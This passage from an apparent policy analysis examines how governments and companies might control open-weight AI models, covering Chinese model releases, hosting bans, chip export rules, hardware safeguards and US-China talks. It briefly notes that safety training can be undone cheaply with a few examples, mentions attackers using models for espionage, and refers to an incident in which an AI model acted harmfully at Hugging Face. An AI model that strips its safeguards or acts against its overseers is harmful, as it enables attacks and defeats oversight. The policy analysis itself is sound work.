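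Ding and Anderson give no test scores, so it is hard to know how much ability the models lost. The method also matters, because refusal training is easier to undo than removing material about attacks from the training data. Li Xiaojian, the founder of Fangcun AI, says removing the material is a good balance of cost and effectiveness, but that no current method eliminates the risk.

Alibaba's decision to keep its flagship Qwen model on its own servers has a more certain effect. Outsiders cannot retrain the model, but outside researchers can no longer examine its weights either, and companies such as Airbnb can no longer run it through an American provider unless Alibaba licenses it to one.

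### Why they changed

The timing suggests that the state influenced the changes. They came within weeks of a draft that would ban exports of AI for attacking critical infrastructure, and in early November the state planner announced that it was speeding up safety standards and ethical guidelines for developers. But weeks may be too short for the draft itself to have caused the changes. The ministries had begun preparing it in the first half of the year and had consulted leading companies, so developers could have known what was coming well before October.

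The draft gives developers good reason to keep a general model far from the prohibited entry on malicious code, which explains the reduction in offensive ability fairly well. It does not explain why Alibaba withheld its weights, because a company that publishes a restricted model can get an automatic licence. Officials may have privately asked for more than the draft requires, but there is no direct evidence of this.

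Alibaba had a commercial reason to keep weights closed before the draft appeared, and had already kept Qwen 3 Max closed and sold access through its API. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of a dispute inside the company in January 2026, in which engineers wanted to publish weights in full and managers cared more about API revenue. Alibaba also has a large cloud business that can serve customers, while start-ups with few chips benefit more from letting others run their models. The simplest explanation is that the managers won the dispute.

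Commercial interest is a weaker explanation for the reduced cyber abilities. Security companies pay for models that are good at finding flaws, and Z.ai had used such abilities to promote GLM-5.3. A model with weaker cyber abilities might still reassure foreign customers or make American sanctions less likely, which would matter to Moonshot after the US government accused it of copying Anthropic's model.

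The evidence of a safety motive independent of regulation is strongest for Tencent. Its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a level "where it's actually possible to do harm". Tencent also had two outside firms test Hy4 before release. Satisfying the commerce ministry would not obviously require this, though the tests could also have served to reassure regulators. Moonshot has given outsiders less evidence of its motives.

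How a company handles biological knowledge would help tell these motives apart. The draft's AI controls include entries on cyberattacks but apparently none on help with biological weapons, so a company that also removes dangerous biological knowledge from its models is probably acting on its own concern. The same is probably true of a company that reduces offensive ability in a model it offers only through an API, since the draft does not cover API access. If Alibaba still keeps its flagship model closed once the automatic licence is available, the export rules are unlikely to be the reason.

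### Whether Beijing will restrict open weights

Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that China may come to see its strongest models as too dangerous to release, especially in open form, as the United States had. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide, and the controls lasted 18 days. The United States restricted these models even though they were closed and Anthropic could monitor them, so China might well restrict open models, which nobody can monitor.

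Despite its support for open weights, China also has reason to fear cyberattacks. Its state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that advanced American models could seriously threaten Chinese critical infrastructure. A Chinese open-weight model of similar ability would pose much the same threat, since attackers could use it against any country. Charles Li of TeamT5 thinks Beijing increasingly sees cyber ability as a strategic asset, which would be another reason not to release such capable models openly.

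The first reason for continued openness is China's shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 percent as much as America. Developers abroad can contribute improvements to published models, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to them. Openness also brings customers. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said in 2025 that Americans "just don't accept your API" when it comes from a Chinese company. President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source in July 2026, although Webster notes that Xi also demanded security and controllability in the same speech.

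A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing models changes little, because few people have the hardware to use the largest ones at a scale that would threaten China, and the United States, which has the hardware, also has better models. But attackers can rent a published model from a host without owning the hardware, and the espionage campaign against more than 200 organisations shows how much one group can do with a cheap model.

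Another argument for openness is sovereignty. Chinese ministries, banks and the military want to run models offline on secret data, without a supplier that could cut them off. They need the weights for that, but Beijing could require Alibaba to deliver its best model to ministries without publishing it, which is roughly what Chen's strictest tier would allow. Chipmakers could also receive the weights under contract. Only the benefits from foreign users, such as outside improvements, influence in developing countries and trust in Chinese companies, depend on publishing worldwide.

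Those benefits are large while Chinese models trail the American frontier, and the October draft protects them. They would look smaller if someone used a Chinese open-weight model in a serious attack on a Chinese hospital or power company. Webster thinks a growing cyber threat to Chinese interests is a plausible reason for Beijing to tighten control. The more common prediction is that the Communist Party will act because it fears dissidents, which Webster finds unlikely. Chinese platforms already verify users' identities and monitor what they post, so a dissident with a powerful model would still struggle to reach many people unnoticed.

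Chinese companies therefore seem likely to keep publishing most of their models openly, while holding back a few of the strongest or weakening them before release. The clearest sign of a change would be if the ministry replaced the automatic licence for open releases with a security assessment in the final catalogue, which would give Beijing the power to stop a dangerous model before anyone could download it.

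## Control through model hosts, cloud providers and chips

Even if neither the developer nor its government stops a release, most people still need other companies to use the model. A website stores the weights, a cloud company may run them, and whoever runs them needs advanced chips. Any of these suppliers could refuse service, so governments can try to control a published model through them.

### The path from developer to user

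Moonshot released Kimi K3 by uploading its weights to Hugging Face. Other sites can copy the files, hosts can load them and sell access, and anyone with enough hardware can run them privately.

| Point on the path | Who could refuse | Grounds for refusing | How users can avoid the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download site | Hugging Face, GitHub, China's ModelScope | The site's own rules; copyright notices; a government order | Use another site or an existing copy |
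| Mirror or file-sharing network | The mirror's operator, if it has one | The same, where a court can find the operator | Follow a new link |
| Cloud or inference company | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and many smaller hosts | Terms of service; the model's licence; a government order | Rent from another host, perhaps abroad |
| Hardware | Chip makers, exporters and data centres | Export controls | Smuggle chips, use Chinese ones or rent small amounts |

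Download sites mostly apply their own rules, sometimes inconsistently. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that Hugging Face took down models imitating Xi but left up similar ones of Joe Biden. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) suggests that Hugging Face tends to enforce its policy only after someone reports a model.

American copyright law gives sites a stronger reason to act. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) explains that sites keep their protection from liability only if they remove infringing files when the owner complains. But a complaint has to be about copyright, not danger, and a developer that publishes under an open licence has already permitted copying. Meta had not permitted copying when its first Llama model leaked in 2023. It sent takedown notices to sites hosting copies, then gave up as the model spread and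 people contested the notices, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024).

Tse and colleagues regard download sites and hosts as the main remaining way to check who uses a published model and how. No American law yet requires a cloud company to refuse a dangerous model. Officials have considered an executive order that would impose security requirements and liability on American companies hosting Chinese models, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*.

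### How much memory a 2.8-trillion-parameter model needs

Hosts matter most for the largest models because few people have the hardware to run them. The main obstacle is memory. The weights take up

M = P × b / 8

bytes, where P is the number of parameters and b is the number of bits that store each one. The table applies this to a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of K3. It counts only the chips needed to hold the weights.

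| Precision | Memory for the weights | Nvidia H100 chips (80 GB each) | AMD MI355X chips (309 GB each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 5.6 TB | 70 | 19 |
| 8 bits | 2.8 TB | 35 | 10 |
| 4 bits | 1.4 TB | 18 | 5 |
| 2 bits | 0.7 TB | 9 | 3 |

K3's files take up 1.56 TB. About 2.72 trillion of its parameters belong to its 896 specialised "experts", and Moonshot stores these parameters at 4 bits each. Every group of 32 parameters shares an 8-bit scaling factor, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per parameter, so the experts take up 1.45 TB. The remaining 57 billion or so parameters mostly use 16 bits each and add 0.11 TB.

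K3 uses only a few of its experts for each token, which reduces computation but not memory use. All the experts have to stay loaded because different tokens use different ones (AMD, 2026).

AMD ran K3 on a single server with eight MI355X chips. The weights took 205 GB on each chip, slightly more than an eighth of the total because every chip needs its own copy of some parts. A conversation of one million tokens would add about 15 GB per chip, which would still leave more than a quarter of the memory free. NVIDIA tested its own version of K3 on eight B300 chips, according to the model's Hugging Face page.

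Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips, presumably for companies that serve many users at once. AMD made no claims about speed and tested only short inputs. But eight chips are enough for a small group that wants a private copy and can accept slow answers.

*老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (快刀青衣, 2026) estimates that 64 chips would cost about 17 million yuan (roughly $2.4 million) and draw nearly 45 kilowatts. At the same price per chip, eight would cost about $300,000. Almost no hobbyists could afford that, but a bank, a large criminal group or an intelligence agency could.

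Attackers may not need to buy any chips. The espionage group Vapor Panda used 1.4 billion input tokens in one intrusion. At the price DeepSeek charged for V4 Flash in July, those tokens would cost less than $400.

### Smaller and compressed versions

A model with 32 billion parameters needs about 16 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. A 7-billion-parameter model needs 3.5 GB and can run on a laptop. Most people who ran "DeepSeek-R1" at home in 2025 were using distilled models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, not the full 671-billion-parameter model.

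Moonshot has not published small versions of K3, and the full model is hard to compress further. As a user on Hugging Face's forum pointed out, converting K3 to another 4-bit format saves no space because it is already at 4 bits. A 2-bit version would take up about half the space, but compression that severe usually makes a model less accurate, and the weights still would not fit on a home computer.

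The size of today's strongest models therefore mostly delays private use rather than preventing it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched frontier models within a year. If that continues, people could run a model with K3's abilities at home by about the summer of 2027, where cloud companies could not block its use.

### Whether a ban would stop anyone

Tony Peng, a journalist quoted by MacCarthy, says an American ban on published weights would stop only lawful companies and researchers, since malicious actors abroad would still download the weights. MacCarthy replies that American law reaches the sites and cloud companies those actors would need, so a ban would drive dangerous models underground. He accepts that foreign hosts and customers would remain largely beyond the law's reach.

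A ban could also send users to those foreign hosts. According to The Decoder, Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that the government would create just enough legal risk to deter regulated companies from using Chinese models. He wrote that scaring the large cloud companies away from hosting the models as well would drive start-ups to "sketchier providers".

The best evidence comes from image models that people use to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. In May 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai banned models of real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* described the site as a critical resource for making such images. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users then organised on the chat service Discord to save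 the models and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face.

Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the uploads violated Hugging Face's own policy and were easy to find with a public search tool. The article added that neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had explicitly banned distributing tools for making deepfake porn, so the site was under less legal pressure to remove the tools than to remove the images.

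Other researchers have measured how often models stay available after a site removes them. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found 23,947 image models across eight sites with descriptions that advertised uses major sites prohibit or restrict. About 41 percent had copies on other sites, and 12 percent were still available through an archive called CivArchive after their original site had banned them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied models that users shared on the forum 4chan, nearly all through a single archive. Of the models on that archive, 63 percent had disappeared from their original site at least once but could still be downloaded.

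These figures show that removal rarely destroys a popular model, but not how many people it stops. The totals omit people who gave up looking and models that vanished completely, since researchers can count only the models they can still find. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) reports that 4chan users mentioned such tools more often for a short time about two months after Civitai's ban. The increase suggests that some users moved to the forum, but also that they could no longer get everything they wanted from Civitai.

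Reliance on one archive, CivArchive, is also a weakness, because it mostly links to files on other sites and would lose much of its value if those sites removed the files together. Civitai acted alone, and Hugging Face, a much larger company, kept hosting what Civitai had banned. A legal duty that applied to every major site at once would probably work better than Civitai's ban did.

The comparison with K3 is imperfect because many of these image models are small enough to run on a home computer. K3 is much bigger, but it is not hard to copy. A home connection of 100 megabits per second could download it in about 35 hours, and it would fit on an ordinary 2 TB disk. Running it is difficult, so a ban on hosting would restrict access to K3 more than a ban on downloads would.

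A hosting ban would mainly affect people who rent models, including low-skilled attackers and a far larger number of lawful businesses. It would do little against a state-backed group with its own servers. Governments could reduce the harm to businesses by requiring hosts to verify customers and watch for attacks instead of refusing to offer the model. Businesses would then have no reason to switch to a host abroad, though attackers still could.

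### The American rule on data centres

The United States has much more experience controlling chips than controlling hosts. Before November 2026 it already required licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). But a Chinese company could rent chips that someone else owned. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* (January 2025), the analyst Dylan Patel named ByteDance, TikTok's owner, as one of the biggest customers of several cloud companies, including Oracle and Google.

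A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", measured at one data centre or across linked ones (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)).

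A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar figure of about 750.

The rule also covers chips that are already installed. Data centres that serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Suppliers must keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, the supplier must presume the use is prohibited, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Customers cannot avoid the rule by renting through an intermediary. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia,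 Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, with an exception for American companies.

The limit restricts training much more than use. If 750 H100s ran at 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed, they would take about 130 days to perform the 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations that trained DeepSeek-V3. They would take about two years to perform 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, the higher estimate for training Kimi K3. But the same chips could run around 30 copies of K3 at once. A hacking group that rented a few dozen chips would be far below the limit.

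The rule also formally abolished the Biden administration's unenforced control on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). American export policy now focuses on the chips used to train and run models.

### Slowing a developer without making it safer

None of these accounts of the rule mentions a safety condition. A Chinese company that obtains a licence does not have to test its models. A company that is refused one can still train models more slowly and publish whatever it likes. The delay gives defenders more time, but the eventual model may be just as dangerous.

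Chip controls may also encourage Chinese companies to publish weights, since the shortage of computing power is already one of the main arguments for openness in China. If Moonshot can no longer rent enough chips abroad to run its own service, publishing the weights of its next model will look more attractive.

The Commerce Department could use licences to ask for safer conduct. It considers applications for data centres case by case, so it could in principle approve one on condition that the Chinese customer let outsiders test its models before publishing them. The government has already attached a condition to chip sales. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) recounts that in August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

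Such a bargain would work only while Chinese developers need American chips and cannot easily get them another way. White House officials have accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted Nvidia hardware, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. Gomes cites an American prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $30,000 each, that would be more than 5,000 chips, or seven times the new limit.

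China is also developing a substitute for Nvidia's chips. Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei’s AI Chips* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Information, describes Huawei engineers working on future chips in DeepSeek's offices. Huawei plans to give DeepSeek most of the supply of its next training chip in 2027. Huawei's chips are still weaker than Nvidia's best, so the United States still has some bargaining power, but probably less each year.

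### Moving control from weights to hardware

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that governments should build safeguards into chips instead of trying to contain weights. People can copy weights at almost no cost, but only a few companies can make advanced chips. Gomes also thinks that restricting weights without offering an alternative pushes users towards unsupervised hosts and smuggled hardware, where governments see less of what users do.

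One proposal, FlexHEG, would put a tamper-proof security processor in each AI chip. It could confirm, for example, that a training run had stayed below a certain number of operations without revealing the model or the data. Gomes suggests starting with three rules:

- chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a set size;
- the most capable models would run only on approved hardware, which would prevent unauthorised copies;
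- chips would check in periodically with a licensing authority and lose some of their performance if they did not.

The first rule would help to enforce compute thresholds, because a regulator could check a foreign developer's total compute without relying on the developer's own figures. It would help much less with modified models. Gomes notes that researchers removed a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. No practical threshold would be low enough to cover a training run that small.

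The second rule conflicts with open release. If K3 ran only on approved chips, its weights would be public, but users would still need permission to run them. If Moonshot published the weights in the ordinary way, anyone could run them on older chips that lack the security processor. It would also be hard to determine from a chip's operation count whether a model is attacking a network or testing its defences.

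Gomes accepts that older chips will stay in use for years, but expects their share of the world's computing to shrink as new ones replace them. This depends on chip makers taking part. If Huawei did not, developers who wanted to avoid the rules could buy its chips. The technology is also unfinished. Most secure processing now runs on ordinary processors, and in one set of tests Gomes cites, AI chips ran models about 12 times faster than ordinary processors did.

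The strongest objection is that a government with enough control over chips to slow down a dangerous training run could do the same to the computers of a political opponent or foreign competitor. Gomes would require several parties to approve any shutdown, keep public records of each one and make the powers expire unless lawmakers renewed them. Even so, a remote off switch could deter allied countries from buying the chips, and would give governments that distrust Washington another reason to choose Huawei.

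## National sovereignty and agreements between states

Governments that fear the United States could remotely shut off their chips have a similar reason to avoid models they can reach only through an American company's servers. Many want to hold model weights themselves, and they may oppose safety rules that would stop developers from publishing them. But a published model can do harm in any country, so governments also have reason to agree on common rules.

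### What a state gains from holding weights

When a tax office uses a model on foreign servers, it must send its files abroad and trust the company that runs the servers and the government with power over that company. With the weights, the office can run the model on its own machines, without an internet connection. A closed model from a domestic company would also keep the files in the country, but the company could cut off the service. Chinese scholars cited by Cheung and Wang make this argument for open weights, and one of them, Gu Lingyun, calls such models "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty".

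Foreign users of American models have already lost access once, when US controls led Anthropic to suspend two Claude models in June 2026. An agency in Lisbon that relied on one of them would have had to replace it immediately, while an agency running its own copy of Qwen would have been unaffected.

Open weights also let a country adapt a model to its own languages. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent version of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages, on Alibaba's Qwen. The programme could train Qwen further on Thai or Indonesian text without asking Alibaba, and for far less than training a model from scratch would cost. Alibaba can't take back the weights it has released, though it can decline to publish those of later models, as it did with its latest flagship. A national programme that adapts a foreign model needs to repeat the safety tests afterwards.

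France's armed forces ministry has a framework agreement with Mistral, a French developer, that lets the forces run the company's models on infrastructure under French control. A state can therefore hold a model's weights by contract, without the developer publishing them. In its Apply AI strategy of October 2025, the European Commission encouraged public bodies to buy European AI, with an emphasis on open-source models.

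Buying AI from a domestic developer for the sake of national independence does not by itself improve safety, and Mistral ranked last in the Future of Life Institute's safety index. But a ministry that signs a large contract can ask the developer for its unpublished tests for dangerous capabilities, which gives France more influence over Mistral than most governments have over any developer.

### Weights without chips

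A country that has model weights but few chips still depends on others. Gomes cites a 2024 study that found public cloud data centres with AI chips in only 30 countries. China and the United States had 49 of the 101 cloud regions with such chips. By 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's AI clusters, and China had about 15 percent. Most other countries can run small models on ordinary servers but can't train a large one.

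The price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Gomes argues that cheap foreign services still don't make national models unnecessary, because a low price doesn't change who controls the service, and being able to afford a model doesn't teach a country how to adapt one to its own laws and language.

Singapore relies on a Chinese company for new versions of Qwen and on American suppliers for the best chips, which now need a US licence. China objected to the new chip rule and threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that President Trump said in November he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. If he carried that out, countries without their own data centres would have fewer places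 to run the weights they hold.

As an alternative, President Xi has proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Members with few chips could presumably run models on the platform, but they would then depend on its operator.

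### Whether safety rules protect the leaders' own companies

Countries behind in AI have reason to suspect rules written by those ahead. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan's representative warned that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, interprets this as criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few top models over open-source ones. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose chief executives addressed the same meeting, sell closed models. The extensive testing they propose would be easiest for a few well-funded companies.

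Small developers worry about the cost of testing because it would take a larger share of their revenue. If a full set of tests for one model cost $2 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.02 percent of it on the tests, while a laboratory with $40 million would spend 5 percent.

American officials have given critics some grounds for suspicion. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. By that reasoning, almost anything that holds back a foreign competitor counts as a safety measure.

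Other countries mix safety with commercial interest too. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor quoted by Cheung and Wang, expects countries that adopt China's open models to "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU AI Act, partly to protect start-ups such as Mistral.

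The case for common rules is that severe harms cross borders. The espionage group Vapor Panda used DeepSeek to target foreign ministries. A virus made with a model's help could spread far beyond the country where the developer released the weights. Countries with fragile hospitals and outdated software would probably suffer most. Pakistan therefore has a reason to want foreign models tested even if no Pakistani company builds its own.

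A rule can reduce harm and also protect companies in the leading countries, so its terms matter more than the motives behind it. A requirement to test whether models can help someone develop biological weapons is easier to defend if it applies to Amazon's Ergo as well as to Kimi, if public laboratories test small developers' models for free, and if countries without frontier developers help set the thresholds. American chip controls are harder to defend on these grounds because they set no safety condition.

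### An example with two countries

Özcan and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. Countries face the same problem, since a country that makes its developers delay a release may only lose business to one that doesn't.

Suppose that two countries, Arden and Belmar, each have a developer with a new open-weight model. Each government can have the model tested before release or let the developer release it at once. The numbers are invented and stand for the benefit to the whole country:

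- If both countries test, each gets 10 points.
- A country that releases while the other tests gains 3 points from new customers. The country that tests alone loses 5, because its developer loses investors as well as customers.
- Every untested release does 2 points of harm to each country, since attackers anywhere can download the model.

If Arden releases and Belmar tests, Arden gets 10 + 3 − 2 = 11 points and Belmar gets 10 − 5 − 2 = 3. If both release, neither gains customers from the other, but each suffers harm from two models and gets 10 − 2 − 2 = 6. The table shows Arden's points, and Belmar's are the same with the roles swapped.

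| Arden | Belmar | Starting values | Harm of 4 per release | Market penalty of 2 | Market penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Tests | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Releases | Tests | 11 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Tests | Releases | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Releases | Releases | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

With the starting values, Arden does better by releasing, whatever Belmar does. It gets 11 instead of 10 if Belmar tests, and 6 instead of 3 if Belmar releases. Belmar reasons the same way, so both release and get 6, although each would get 10 if both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

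Shared evidence can change the result by correcting what the governments believe. Suppose that scientists from both countries study earlier releases together and find that an untested model does 4 points of harm, twice what either government had assumed. Arden now prefers to test if Belmar tests (10 instead of 9), but still prefers to release if Belmar releases (2 instead of 1). Each country will test if it trusts the other to do so. If *p* is the probability that Belmar tests, Arden should test when

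10*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 9*p* + 2(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above one half. Evidence that Belmar really is testing would therefore help as well. The scientists could also find that the harm is smaller than the governments had thought, which would weaken the case for testing.

A market-access penalty gives countries a reason to test their models even if beliefs about harm stay the same. Suppose each country restricts untested foreign models, which lowers the releasing country's payoff by 2 points. Again, each will test if it expects the other to. With a penalty of 4, testing is the better choice whatever the other country does.

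A penalty below 1 point changes nothing, because releasing alone would still bring in more than 10. For open-weight developers the penalty may well be that small, since a company that gives its weights away has little foreign income to lose. The figures in the table also depend on each country applying the penalty even when its own developer has skipped the tests. If only a country that tests its own models could impose it, two countries that both release would face no penalty and have no reason to stop.

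In the example, Arden and Belmar choose only once, but real developers publish new models every few months. Repetition makes cooperation easier. If Belmar stopped testing after Arden's first untested release, Arden would gain 1 point once and then lose 4 in every later round. But this works only if Belmar can tell whether Arden tested. Anyone can see when weights appear on Hugging Face, but not what the developer did beforehand.

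A third country can also undo an agreement. If a developer there publishes an untested model, Arden and Belmar suffer any harm it causes, however careful they are, and their own developers may lose customers while waiting for tests to finish.

Developers, as well as governments, decide whether to follow the rules. If two countries each had five developers, and each developer independently had a 90 percent chance of following the rules, all ten would do so only about 35 percent of the time. Otherwise, at least one untested model would be available to everyone.

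### The talks between the United States and China

Arden and Belmar are equals, whereas Trump thinks the United States is far ahead of China and sees that lead as a reason not to share. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said after meeting Xi in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the lead at a year or more, which is longer than the published estimates for open-weight models. He also ruled out slowing American development.

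On 20 September Bessent nevertheless met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and they agreed to set up a dialogue on common goals and threats. The US proposed that the governments notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. US export controls were not on the agenda for the AI talks, although looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI, but officials had already discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, under the Biden administration.

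The summit that followed produced two agreements on AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) that the countries would hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House text, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither passage mentions developers, testing or open weights.

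Bessent later said the talks could also cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. That spread is the main danger of open weights. On 10 November he said both sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

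A week after that speech, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel would suit an accident like the one at Hugging Face, where OpenAI could find out what its own model had done. It would work less well for downloaded models, whose developers may never hear of an attack. For open weights, a warning before publication would be more useful. Beijing could tell Washington, for example, that a developer was about to publish a model with new hacking abilities, so that software companies could prepare. Neither government has announced that it would use the channel this way.

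Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that a human must always take part in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement concerns armed forces, not the companies that publish models.

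On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not say what they would contain or give a timetable, according to KJZZ. The day before, he had told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two statements are compatible if he would accept a bargain with Xi but not rules from an international body. By early December, the talks had not produced any obligations for developers or a way to verify compliance.

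### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also worked with countries that are not at the frontier. In July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization. Asia Times (2026) counts 28 partner nations, presumably excluding China. Most of the members are developing countries, and no major Western democracy joined.

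The organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, aims to close the "intelligence gap" between rich and poor countries. Cheung and Wang compare it with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China proposed more than a decade ago to finance development. A bank has to approve and pay for each project, but China's developers have already published their models, so members received the main benefit before they joined.

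The organisation's stated aims and accounts of its founding include no safety duties for developers and no system of verification. Its membership could still make it important for safety. If it gave members test results along with the models, a health ministry in a country without a testing laboratory could choose a model on better evidence. Members could also jointly ask Alibaba or DeepSeek to test models in the members' languages. But they have little leverage while they depend on Chinese developers to keep publishing models, and China has little reason to restrict the technology that attracts them.

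### The United Nations and the safety institutes

China wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI, while Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it. The UN's main contribution so far is an independent scientific panel of 40 experts, which the General Assembly created in 2025 to assess evidence on AI. The Assembly approved the panel's members in 2026 over American objections. The panel summarises research for governments without prescribing policy, and it cannot inspect a company or demand an unreleased model.

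The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is separate from the UN panel, although Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the report, also co-chairs the panel. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, more than 100 experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations guided the report. The report recommends no specific policies. Developers often keep key information to themselves, which is an obstacle for the report as well as for outside evaluators.

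Such reports serve as the shared evidence in the Arden and Belmar example. A Chinese official may distrust an American estimate of the danger from open weights but accept one that Chinese scientists helped write. The reports help governments agree on how serious the harm is, but not on whether to trust each other, because governments can't use them to check whether a particular developer has tested its latest model.

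Britain, the United States, Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the EU and others formed an international network of national safety institutes in November 2024. In its first joint exercise, the network tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose published weights let several teams study the same model. British and American testers later assessed Kimi K3 together. The network imposes no obligations on developers, and China is not a member.

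| Arrangement | Duties for developers | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | None | Nobody |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | None announced | Nobody |
| UN scientific panel | None | Nobody; the panel assesses research |
| Network of safety institutes | None | Nobody, though members can test published models |

Broader meetings have not filled the gap. Özcan and colleagues explain that at the Paris summit in February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed open-source AI development without addressing the special risks of advanced models. The United States and Britain did not sign.

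### Three forms of agreement

States could go further in three ways, which differ mainly in how much each government would have to trust the others.

| | Full agreement | Mutual recognition of tests | Narrow technical cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What governments accept | Common red lines, required tests and penalties | Each other's test results | Exchange of methods and warnings |
| Duty for developers | Test, and withhold a model that crosses a red line | Pass one recognised test to enter several markets | None |
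| Who checks | An international body or foreign inspectors | Approved national laboratories, with repeat tests by the other side | Each country checks its own developers |
| Main weakness | Governments may never agree | A laboratory may favour its own country's companies | Developers can ignore the results |

#### Full agreement

Only a full agreement would oblige a developer and its foreign rivals alike to keep dangerous weights private. Gomes proposes a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can count and weigh the uranium at nuclear facilities. AI inspectors would instead have to examine a model on a company's servers before publication, and no government has offered a rival that kind of access. The agreement would also need to cover every country with a capable developer, since weights published in one country can be downloaded anywhere.

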